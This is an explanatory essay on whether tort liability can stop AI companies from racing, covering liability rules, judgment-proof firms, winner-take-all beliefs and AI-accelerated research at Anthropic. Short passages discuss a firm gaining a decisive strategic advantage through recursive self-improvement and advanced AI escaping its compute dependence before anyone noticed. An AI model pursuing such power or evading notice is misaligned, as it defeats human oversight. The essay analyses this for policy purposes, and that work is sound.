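# Winner-take-all expectations and the failure of AI liability to deter racing

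## How is liability meant to restrain AI companies, and why might it fail in a race?

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. In the United States and other common law countries, much of it comes from tort law, a set of largely judge-made rules that let injured people sue whoever injured them. Tort law compensates victims and is also meant to deter harm, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to cause less. A growing number of lawyers and politicians want to use this deterrent effect on companies that build advanced AI.

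Liability may fail to restrain AI companies if they are racing, which means developing or releasing AI faster, and with less precaution, than they would if no rival could overtake them. A company may also have a winner-take-all expectation, the belief that whoever first builds general AI (AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work) will gain most of the market, or lasting power over rivals, leaving little for the others. A company that believes this may see a potential lawsuit as a small cost, or expect that nobody will ever be able to collect the damages.

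### How the threat of paying changes a decision

Suppose a company is deciding whether to spend $2 million on extra safety tests before it releases a model. The tests would reduce the chance of the model doing $100 million of damage to other people from 5% to 1%. If nobody can sue, the tests cost the company $2 million and save it nothing. If the company has to pay for the damage, the tests reduce its expected bill (the chance of harm times the size of the payment) from $5 million to $1 million. Spending $2 million now saves the company $4 million, so it has a reason to run the tests even if no official orders it to.

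Economists call damage that falls on outsiders a negative externality. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, treats it as the core problem of advanced AI, because training and releasing these systems creates risks, some of them catastrophic, that developers do not bear. Liability makes the company pay for the harm it causes. Companies act on the judgments they expect, so liability affects their choices in advance, whether or not a court ever orders them to pay.

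The incentive therefore also weakens whenever the company has reason to think it won't have to pay damages. Suppose half the victims in the example could never show who was responsible. The expected saving from the tests would drop to $2 million, exactly what they cost, so the company would gain nothing by running them. This is a realistic worry for AI. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to help steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

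### The rules that decide who pays

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm its product causes only if it failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes the company pay for the harm it caused however careful it was. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) gives the usual example of a tiger, whose owner is liable in many jurisdictions for anyone it hurts, whatever precautions the owner took. American courts apply strict liability to a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and van der Merwe and colleagues describe the courts as quite hesitant to add to that list.

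The choice between negligence and strict liability matters in a race. Negligence gives a company reason to meet the standard of reasonable care but little reason to exceed it. Courts set that standard partly by looking at industry standards and customs, so it could fall if every company cuts corners at once. Strict liability gives a company reason to take any precaution that costs less than it saves, including ones that no competitor has adopted.

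Courts add punitive damages on top of compensation to punish the defendant and deter others. One argument for them is that they can make up for victims who never win in court. If only half the victims win, doubling what each winner receives makes the defendant's expected payment equal the full harm. But American courts usually require malice or recklessness, and Weil notes that they are reluctant to allow punitive damages that are a high multiple of the compensation.

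Under limited liability, if a company cannot pay its debts, its shareholders lose the value of their shares, but creditors generally cannot take the shareholders' houses or savings. A company that cannot pay the full damages it owes is called judgment-proof. This depends on the size of the claim as well as the company's assets, so a firm with $1 trillion in assets is judgment-proof against a claim for $2 trillion.

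### Who is liable today

As of late 2026, US law on AI liability is unsettled. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. No state court has clearly resolved whether software is a "product", which would bring in product liability rules, some of which impose liability without fault. California bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Courts have hardly begun to deal with break-ins to other people's computers by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, reported that a nonprofit had sued OpenAI over one such break-in, at the technology company Hugging Face. Two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act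 and the CLAIM Act, would make the developers of AI agents liable for hacking. Both were still proposals on 18 November, when the law firm Crowell & Moring published *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. The directive treats software, including cloud services, as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose servers an AI agent had broken into could not use the directive. Countries are implementing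 it at different speeds. Germany published its law on 27 October, while Spain was still at an early stage that month, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament were arguing in October over whether to bring it back.

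Ramakrishnan observes that American product liability will not cover many harms from models that a developer uses only in-house, since there is no sale. This gap matters in a race because a company in a hurry may well use its most capable systems internally for some time before selling them.

### The company's bet in symbols

A little notation makes the objection easier to examine. Let q be the company's chance of winning the race, and V the prize, meaning what winning is worth to the company or its leaders. Let h be the chance that the company causes serious harm, and L the judgment, the sum a court then orders it to pay. Finally, let A stand for its collectible assets, the most that claimants can in practice recover from the company and its insurers. The company's expected payoff is

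qV − h × min(L, A)

where min(L, A) is whichever of the two sums is smaller. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company has a 25% chance of a prize worth $200 billion and a 10% chance of causing harm for which a court would award $300 billion, while claimants could collect only $100 billion. Its expected payoff is $50 billion minus $10 billion, or $40 billion. If it could pay the whole award, the figure would be $20 billion.

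A company that races by moving faster and testing less raises q, and usually h as well. Liability deters racing only if racing raises the company's expected payment by more than its expected prize. A larger judgment L strengthens deterrence until L reaches A, after which further increases make no difference to the company.

The formula is deliberately simple. It leaves out the company's spending on research and precautions, as well as the damage a catastrophe would do to the company itself. It counts a dollar lost as equal to a dollar won, which a cautious board would not do, and it assumes that every serious harm leads to a judgment. It also uses the same A for winners and losers, though a winner would presumably own far more. V need not be money, since leaders may want lasting influence or want to keep it out of a rival's hands, and such motives are hard to offset with damages.

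### Four claims inside one objection

People who doubt that liability can slow a race often treat several separate arguments as one. There are at least four, and each could be true while the others are false.

1. Losses have a ceiling. A company can pay no more than its collectible assets, so any harm beyond A adds nothing to its expected bill, and a risk of $10 trillion in damage may weigh no more with it than a risk of plain bankruptcy.
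2. The prize outweighs any likely judgment. If V is large enough, even a small rise in the chance of winning is worth more than the extra damages the company expects to pay, and this could hold for a company able to pay every claim in full.
3. A shared catastrophe harms a company whether or not it leads. If a rival's system could do the same damage, a company that slows down gives up part of its chance at the prize and remains exposed to the disaster.
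4. Nobody can enforce the judgment. After a bad enough catastrophe there may be no working court to collect damages, and a company with a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, including states) could refuse to pay.

In the formula, the A inside the brackets is the ceiling on losses, and V is the size of the prize. The formula has no term for the company's own damage, which is where a shared catastrophe would appear. If nobody can enforce a judgment, the whole payment is zero.

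Writers on AI liability do not always distinguish bankruptcy from the collapse of the courts. Weil, for instance, uses "uninsurable" for risks of harm too large to compensate in practice, whether because a court's award would bankrupt the company or because the disaster would have left the legal system unable to function. The two cases give the company different incentives. A bankrupt company still hands over everything it has, so it faces an expected loss of h times A. A company that expects the courts to be gone faces no expected legal loss, however rich it is. Compulsory insurance could help in the first case by raising A, but it is of little use in the second, where no court is left to order payment.

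### How much weight should liability carry?

Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law a "subsidiary" role. They would probably choose agency regulation over liability if they could have only one. They value liability as a stopgap, since the United States had little regulation of advanced AI when they wrote, and as a supplement once regulation is in place. Judges can weigh each case on its facts as the technology changes, many courts are harder to lobby than a single agency, and the prospect of damages raises the cost of breaking a safety rule.

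Liability may fail to restrain AI companies because the harms could be very large and the courts are slow. Judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" liability is unfair. Even when they do not, a company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of damages gives it no financial reason to guard against losses beyond what it is worth. A tort claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle first, which leaves courts few chances to develop the law. Companies that release new models every few months would therefore make many decisions before the rules were clear.

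Weil agrees that existing law falls short on very large harms, but he thinks legislatures or courts can repair it, mainly through punitive damages for near misses, in which conduct that risked a catastrophe caused only harm small enough to compensate. He wants liability at the centre because regulators understand these systems less well than the companies that build them, and because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. No agency could therefore write rules that would ensure safety, short of banning models beyond a certain capability. A company that must pay for the risks it creates has a reason to look for safety methods that no rulebook contains. To address concerns about speed, he would have legislatures set the liability rules in advance.

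Much of the dispute is about whether dangerous conduct will cause smaller accidents before a catastrophe. Weil accepts that his punitive damages would do little if such accidents are unlikely, because a company could then take the catastrophic risk without expecting to pay for a near miss. Ramakrishnan has since raised a different problem. The prospect of being sued can discourage a developer from investigating its systems' dangers and disclosing what it finds, although society depends heavily on developers to discover them. He thinks no change to the liability rules can adequately fix this. He concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse, and that regulation before harm occurs is urgently needed.

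The two sides disagree less about racing than their titles suggest. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil writes that "winner-take-all race dynamics" may distort the market in ways other than the risk to outsiders and the shortage of safety research. His companion essay gives an example of competitive pressure that lawsuits could not address. Suppose that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and draw closer to the leaders, OpenAI hurries in response, and the system OpenAI releases hurts people. Meta helped cause the harm, but Weil considers it implausible to hold Meta liable for harm this indirect.

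For problems of this sort, Weil looks to other instruments, including international coordination and exemptions from antitrust law, which could let rivals agree to slow down. He calls these adjuncts to liability. Whether they should remain secondary depends on how large the distortions from racing are, which neither essay estimates. Liability can remain the main instrument if those distortions are small compared with companies' ordinary failure to pay for the harm they cause, but if they are large, policy would have to rely mostly on the adjuncts.

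## Do AI leaders expect the first general AI to win everything, and are they right?

How far racing distorts a company's choices depends on V, the prize its leaders expect for winning. AI leaders have described different versions of that prize in private emails, fundraising papers, a share prospectus and interviews. Some expect the winner to keep a market, some fear that the winner could dominate everyone else, and others want to win mainly because they do not trust whoever would otherwise come first. Evidence against one of these beliefs may not weaken the other two.

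### Three beliefs about coming first

The belief in a lasting market lead rests on scale and capital. Training a leading model takes more computing power, or compute, than most companies can afford. The best model attracts the most customers, and their money pays for the compute to train the next one. A company that falls behind earns less, buys less compute and falls further behind. On this view V is large, but it is still a sum of money limited by the size of the market.

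The belief in a decisive strategic advantage needs a stronger mechanism, because outselling rivals is far from dominating states. The usual candidate is AI that speeds up AI research. Suppose company B is four months behind company A, and both improve at the same steady pace. A then builds a model that doubles the speed of its research. B gets the same doubling when it builds an equally good model four months later, but by then A has made eight months' progress at the old pace. B is still four months behind in time, but the gap between their systems has doubled from four months of progress to eight. If research speed kept doubling every four months at both companies, A's lead after a year would be 32 months of progress at the old pace.

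The size of a lead is roughly how far rivals trail in time, multiplied by the leader's current speed. A delay of a few months could therefore become an overwhelming lead if research kept accelerating, while a single speed-up that rivals soon matched would widen the gap only once. Copying shrinks the lead by shortening the delay.

Distrust of rivals can make a leader hurry even if winning brings no profit. The leader may think that somebody will build general AI regardless, and that a rival would build it more recklessly or use it for worse ends. V then includes the harm the leader expects from a rival's victory, and even a very large court judgment may seem worth paying to prevent that harm.

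### What leaders have said, and to whom

Private emails are good evidence of these beliefs because their writers were not trying to impress the public. A prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, is also good evidence because a company that misleads investors in one can be sued. Interviews are weaker evidence because the speaker risks very little, and second-hand remarks are weaker still.

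Distrust of Google helped lead to OpenAI's founding. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founding scientists, warned Musk and Altman in an email that the company structure they were discussing could give Musk absolute control over general AI. Musk had feared that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could create an AI dictatorship, and Sutskever thought it unwise to create the same danger at OpenAI. Both emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. They are about a decade old, but they show that the founders took the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage seriously enough to quarrel over who might hold it.

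The plainest prediction of a lasting market lead comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In a 2023 fundraising document, which TechCrunch reported on that April, Anthropic told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. It was raising money, so it had a reason to make the rewards look large and permanent.

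Anthropic was less confident when it applied to sell shares to the public. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October and amended several times in November, it warned that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. It also told investors that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most capable models, and that many of its competitors for compute have significantly more money, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds better AI. He paraphrases Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this.

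Anthropic thus expects to lose a great deal if it falls behind, but it doesn't claim that its position would be secure if it led. Such a race can still push a company to hurry, because its decision depends on the difference between winning and losing. That difference can be large because losing is ruinous, even if a win lasts only until the next model.

Anthropic told investors that the research firm IDC estimates AI will have a cumulative effect of $22.5 trillion on the world economy through 2031, and said this was probably too low, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions a reported $30 trillion for the company's total addressable market, which is the revenue available if every possible customer bought. Neither figure is a forecast of what one company will earn.

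The warning about narrowing differences may be partly routine, since companies commonly list many risks before they go public, as the finance professor Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic's spending is harder to dismiss. The company has committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure and some running to 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. A company would make commitments on this scale only if it expected a very large prize or thought it could not survive without the compute.

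In 2019 Altman told an audience that general AI might let OpenAI capture all the future value in the reachable universe, which was his reason for capping what its investors could earn. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of spending too little on AI was dramatically greater than the risk of spending too much. He added that Google could put surplus data centres to other uses, so the remark is only weak evidence of a winner-take-all expectation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta mentioned no such fallback on a podcast in September 2025. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he thought the risk of being late to superintelligence was higher. In June 2025 Musk said he had returned to AI because he thought it would happen with or without him, and he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

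In 2024 the investor Gavin Baker claimed on a podcast that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had often told colleagues he would rather go bankrupt than lose the AI race. This remark matters most for liability because bankruptcy is the worst that a damages award can do to a company. If Page meant it, that threat would not deter him. But this remark also has the weakest evidence behind it. It is hearsay, and Page may have said it to motivate staff without being ready to act on it.

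Some of the same people have made statements that don't fit a winner-take-all view. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any careful project with good values that came close to general AI before it did. Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that AI would stay so competitive that publishing any one model would not give away a large advantage. Meta was publishing its models at the time, so the argument suited him, just as talk of an unbeatable lead had suited Anthropic when it was raising money.

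### Distrust of rivals in 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been the most open about distrust. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that declining to build AI deprives people of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". At the end of November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

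Both essays nevertheless call for slower progress. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the first one. President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". In September, the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that much of the actual slowing down depended on others, including on an antitrust exemption. Anthropic has since taken some steps by itself, including delaying its next training run. The reluctance to go first is what one would expect from a leader who thinks slowing down alone would hand the lead to someone worse, but a leader who simply wanted to protect his revenue would behave in much the same way.

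Amodei writes of "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI, rather than a contest with one winner, and he denies that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He wants a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company attracts staff and customers and its competitors copy its safety practices to keep up. He accepts that this works best for the company in front and that being in front also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi answers that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, and so draws its rivals into both races. Amodei's intentions may be as he describes them, but rivals still have to set their pace in response to Anthropic's.

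### How long have leads lasted?

The best models of 2025 and 2026 now exist, so Anthropic's 2023 prediction can be given a first test. Epoch AI, a research institute, counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Epoch also estimates that open models, which anyone can download and modify, trail closed ones by only about four months on average, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in November. No model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long, and so far nobody is too far ahead to catch.

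Customers also switch to new models quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a company that stopped improving its models could expect to lose sales within a year. Even a company with a long technical lead might earn less than it hopes, because prices are falling. The research firm Morningstar found that the cost of processing a fixed amount of text with AI, at a fixed level of performance, dropped from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents.

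Anthropic's 2026 shows how fast an AI company's position can weaken. Its revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter and by 45% in the third, a slowdown that thezvi attributes partly to its models being temporarily weaker relative to those of OpenAI and others. In August, shareholders were discussing a valuation of $2 trillion. By 10 November, according to Observer's calculation, the top of the company's price range implied about $1.02 trillion. If investors had been sure that Anthropic would win permanently, a single quarter would have given them less reason to change their minds.

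Rivals also learn from the leader's products, since selling access to a model gives competitors some chance to study it. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint thinks these customers probably include other laboratories training their models on Claude's answers. A company could avoid this by keeping its model to itself, but it would then lose the revenue that the scale argument depends on.

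Some of the evidence is more favorable to the idea of a lasting lead. The lead has changed hands often, but mostly among a few companies. Alberto expects others to struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, so on current trends the more likely outcome may be a market shared by two or three firms. Spending is also more concentrated than use. At Vercel, a platform that sends developers' requests to different AI models, open models processed more than half the text in August, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic still collected nearly two-thirds of the money. Customers evidently pay much more for some work than for the rest, so a company could take most of the profit while handling a minority of the traffic.

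Public rankings also miss models that a company has not released. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a post in which Amodei claimed that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, the real gap then was longer than the seven weeks typical of Epoch's count, and Anthropic was willing to give up months of advantage, which is hard to reconcile with believing that every month might decide the race. The claim comes only from Anthropic, and Tech Trenches is sceptical of the company's account of its later delay because outsiders cannot check the original schedule.

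### Could AI research make a lead permanent?

Someone who expects a single winner can accept all this and reply that leads are short only because people still do most of the research, and that the leader will pull away once AI does it. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that "we are not there yet", but said its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average between 2021 and 2025. By September Claude was writing 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, and in the third quarter the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint's account of the prospectus.

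The amount of code a company writes is a poor measure of progress, since it can write a great deal without producing a better model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure progress directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They compared how fast an index of AI ability grew before and after October 2025. The index combines scores on many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability.

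The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's best estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had since risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps about 80%, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If that guess is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

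These estimates are uncertain. Other reasonable analyses gave METR anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, explain that the speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, not to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation METR offers is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress. Before METR published, Todd had similarly suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had been behind on the index and might have caught up. He also thought that an unusually large increase in training compute might have brought some future progress forward, but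 METR's access to internal data makes that explanation less likely.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day before the announcement, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

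None of this amounts to self-sustaining acceleration, in which each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner. People still direct the work at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR's view as that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Staff using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, yet the measured pace of progress had only about doubled. The comparison is loose because the two figures cover different periods and the first comes from interviews and informal polls. But if staff are roughly right about their productivity, much of the extra output is not turning into better models, at least not yet.

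The acceleration could still continue. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi suggests that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, based on what he calls a naive extrapolation. He recognises that extrapolating from one year at one company is risky. Even so, the possibility is real enough that short leads in the past don't guarantee short leads in the future.

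Faster research would produce a runaway winner only if rivals could not speed up as well. At 1.9 times the old pace, a four-month delay equals nearly eight months of earlier progress, which is a bigger advantage but hardly a decisive one. OpenAI aims to have its own automated AI researcher by March 2028. McCandlish defended the redactions partly by arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If a written description would help competitors that much, Anthropic's advantage depends heavily on secrecy, and departing staff, leaks or independent discovery could erode it.

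Another obstacle to a private company gaining a decisive strategic advantage is that it depends on chips and computing infrastructure it does not control. The prospectus warns that most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing is in Taiwan and that Anthropic must compete with richer companies for compute. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers as well as its competitors. They could restrict Anthropic's access to compute if it threatened to dominate them, and governments could restrict all three companies. The gains from an Anthropic victory would also be shared, since Google would profit through its shares and cloud contracts. Sufficiently advanced AI might overcome this dependence, but it would have to do so before anyone noticed and acted.

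The evidence up to December 2026 therefore counts against a lasting market lead for one company, though it is consistent with a lasting lead for a small group. A decisive strategic advantage remains possible but depends on acceleration nobody has yet observed. Distrust of rivals is harder to test with this sort of data, because whether a competitor would be more careless is a judgement about people and governments, and two companies can each believe the other would be.

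### Why a false belief still weakens deterrence

Liability can fail to deter a company from racing if its leaders overestimate the prize for winning. Suppose that racing raises the company's chance of winning from 20% to 25% and its chance of causing serious harm from 6% to 10%, and that claimants could collect $100 billion after such a harm. Racing then adds $4 billion to the company's expected liability. If the leaders think the prize is worth $200 billion, racing adds $10 billion to what they expect to win, so they race. If competition then reduces the prize to $50 billion, they will learn only after taking the risk that racing added just $2.5 billion to the company's expected winnings, and that being careful would have been better for the company as well as for everyone else.

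Leaders who expect general AI to end the competition may be slow to change their minds. They can dismiss every short lead before then as irrelevant, because no company that held one had general AI. Shareholders can't easily overrule founders who believe this. At Anthropic, the seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, although a trust with no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. A court can make a company like this pay more for the harm it causes, but it can't directly lower its leaders' estimate of what they would gain by winning.

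## How does a limit on losses weaken liability?

Liability can also fail when a company's leaders judge the prize correctly, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, since either would take everything. Likewise, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely.

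### A worked example

Suppose an AI company is deciding how much to spend on precautions before it releases a model. If it spends x billion dollars, the chance of a serious accident is 0.1 × e^(−x/5). With no precautions the chance is 10%, and each extra $3.5 billion roughly halves it. An accident would do $1,000 billion of damage, and the company is strictly liable for it.

A company able to pay $1,000 billion in damages has good reason to spend on precautions. The first $3.5 billion cuts the risk from 10% to 5% and saves $50 billion in expected damages. The next $3.5 billion halves the risk again and saves $25 billion, and the pattern continues. The company stops at about $15 billion, when another dollar of precaution would save less than a dollar, and the remaining risk is 0.5%.

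Now suppose the company can lose only $100 billion. Spending the first $3.5 billion on precautions is worthwhile because it cuts expected losses by $5 billion. Another $3.5 billion would cut them by only $2.5 billion, so the company doesn't spend it and leaves the risk at 5%. That is ten times the risk it ran before, even though the model and the cost of precautions haven't changed.

The company chooses x to minimise x + 0.1e^(−x/5) × M, where M is the amount it would pay after an accident, the smaller of the damages L and its collectible assets A. Setting the derivative to zero gives x = 5 ln(M/50). If M is $50 billion or less, the company does best to spend nothing, which fits Shavell's general finding that injurers with few enough assets take no care. The table shows the company's spending and the remaining risk.

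| Most the company can lose | If damages are $1,000 billion | If damages are $10,000 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0, 10% | $0, 10% |
| $100 billion | $3.5 billion, 5% | $3.5 billion, 5% |
| $500 billion | $11.5 billion, 1% | $11.5 billion, 1% |
| $1,000 billion | $15 billion, 0.5% | $15 billion, 0.5% |
| $10,000 billion | $15 billion, 0.5% | $26.5 billion, 0.05% |

Raising the damages tenfold affects only the company that can pay them. An accident that does $10,000 billion of damage would justify spending $26.5 billion on precautions, but the company with $100 billion still spends $3.5 billion and runs a hundred times the risk that it should. This is why Weil attaches his punitive damages to near misses, when a company may still be able to pay them.

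The limit also affects whether the company releases the model. With $100 billion to lose and $1,000 billion of possible damage, it spends $3.5 billion on precautions and expects to pay $5 billion in damages, so it will release any model worth more than $8.5 billion. Even with ideal precautions, the full cost to everyone would be $20 billion. If the model is worth $12 billion, the company gains $3.5 billion by releasing it and leaves outsiders with $45 billion of expected harm that nobody will compensate.

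Shavell points out that negligence is less vulnerable to this problem. A company that takes reasonable care avoids liability entirely, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. If courts required the ideal $15 billion of precautions, a company with about $370 billion to lose would find it cheaper to comply, although it could pay barely a third of the damage. Under strict liability, the same company would spend only $10 billion on precautions. But a company with $100 billion to lose would still choose to be negligent, because its expected cost would be $8.5 billion instead of $15 billion.

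Greater danger can even make a company less careful under a negligence rule. Suppose the damage would be $10,000 billion and courts raised the standard to $26.5 billion. A company with $500 billion would have met the old standard, but it would now find compliance too expensive and spend only $11.5 billion. These figures also assume that courts know the ideal precautions, which is optimistic for a technology its own developers don't fully understand. And because a careful company pays nothing for the harm it still causes, a negligence rule does little to stop it from releasing a model that nobody should release.

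A company with limited assets also has little reason to insure itself. If the company with $100 billion bought cover for $1,000 billion, nine-tenths of the premium would pay for damage that it could otherwise leave to the victims. The law might therefore have to make cover compulsory. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares this remedy with requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets.

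### Why shareholders may prefer the worse gamble

Besides affecting how much a company spends on precautions, a limit on losses can lead it to choose a worse project. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, studied this problem in companies that borrow. They argue that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had invested only $10,000, because the owner would be drawn to projects with enormous payoffs and little chance of success. The owner would keep most of the gains if such a project succeeded but could lose only a small stake if it failed, leaving the lenders with most of the losses.

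Suppose an AI company has $100 billion and must choose between two strategies. The careful one gains $50 billion for certain. The faster one has a 50% chance of gaining $300 billion and a 50% chance of causing an accident that costs $400 billion. On average the faster strategy loses $50 billion, so it is $100 billion worse than the careful one.

The shareholders, however, would hold $150 billion after the careful strategy and either $400 billion or nothing after the faster one. The faster strategy would leave them with $200 billion on average, so they gain $50 billion by choosing it even though it loses money. This gain comes at the expense of the accident victims, who collect only $100 billion of the $400 billion that the company owes them when the gamble fails. That leaves the victims $150 billion short on average.

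Jensen and Meckling's general rule is that owners gain from a worse project if the losses it shifts to creditors are larger than the reduction in the firm's total value. Here the faster strategy shifts $150 billion in losses to the victims and reduces total value by $100 billion, so the owners gain $50 billion.

The shareholders have what economists call a convex payoff. They keep the gains but their losses are limited, so a wider spread of outcomes raises the payoff's expected value. Suppose the faster strategy could gain $700 billion or lose $800 billion at even odds. It would still lose $50 billion on average, but the shareholders could now expect to hold $400 billion, because they would keep all of the extra gain and pay for none of the extra damage.

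Jensen and Meckling connect this with the theory of options. A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. Shareholders in an indebted company have a similar right. They can pay off the debt and keep the company if it is worth more than the debt, or walk away if it is worth less. An option becomes more valuable as the price of the underlying asset becomes more volatile, and shares in an indebted company likewise become more valuable as the company's value becomes more volatile. A large legal claim has the same effect as a debt, since the shareholders keep only what is left after the company pays it.

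Lenders can at least try to protect themselves by charging more interest or by setting loan conditions that limit dividends and further borrowing. If they foresee that the owner will be tempted to take risks, they will pay less for the company's debt, so the owner bears the cost of the bad incentive. Jensen and Meckling doubt that loan conditions can ever cover every risky decision, because lenders would almost have to run the company themselves.

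Victims of an AI accident have no such protection. They never agreed to lend to the company, and most don't know that they might become its creditors, so they cannot charge it in advance for damage it would be unable to pay for. Its owners therefore have even more reason to gamble than Jensen and Meckling's borrowers. Lenders may restrain the company somewhat, since a huge damages claim would hurt them too, but a lender whose loan is secured on the company's data centres has less to fear because it would normally collect from those assets before any victim could.

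### Betting the company

Shavell's model may exaggerate managers' willingness to stake a company's survival on one project, because it counts only the assets the company has today. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm, draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which bankruptcy also costs the owners their future profits. If the company with $100 billion in assets also expected future profits worth $400 billion, it would have $500 billion to lose. In the worked example, it would spend $11.5 billion on precautions instead of $3.5 billion and cut the risk from 5% to 1%.

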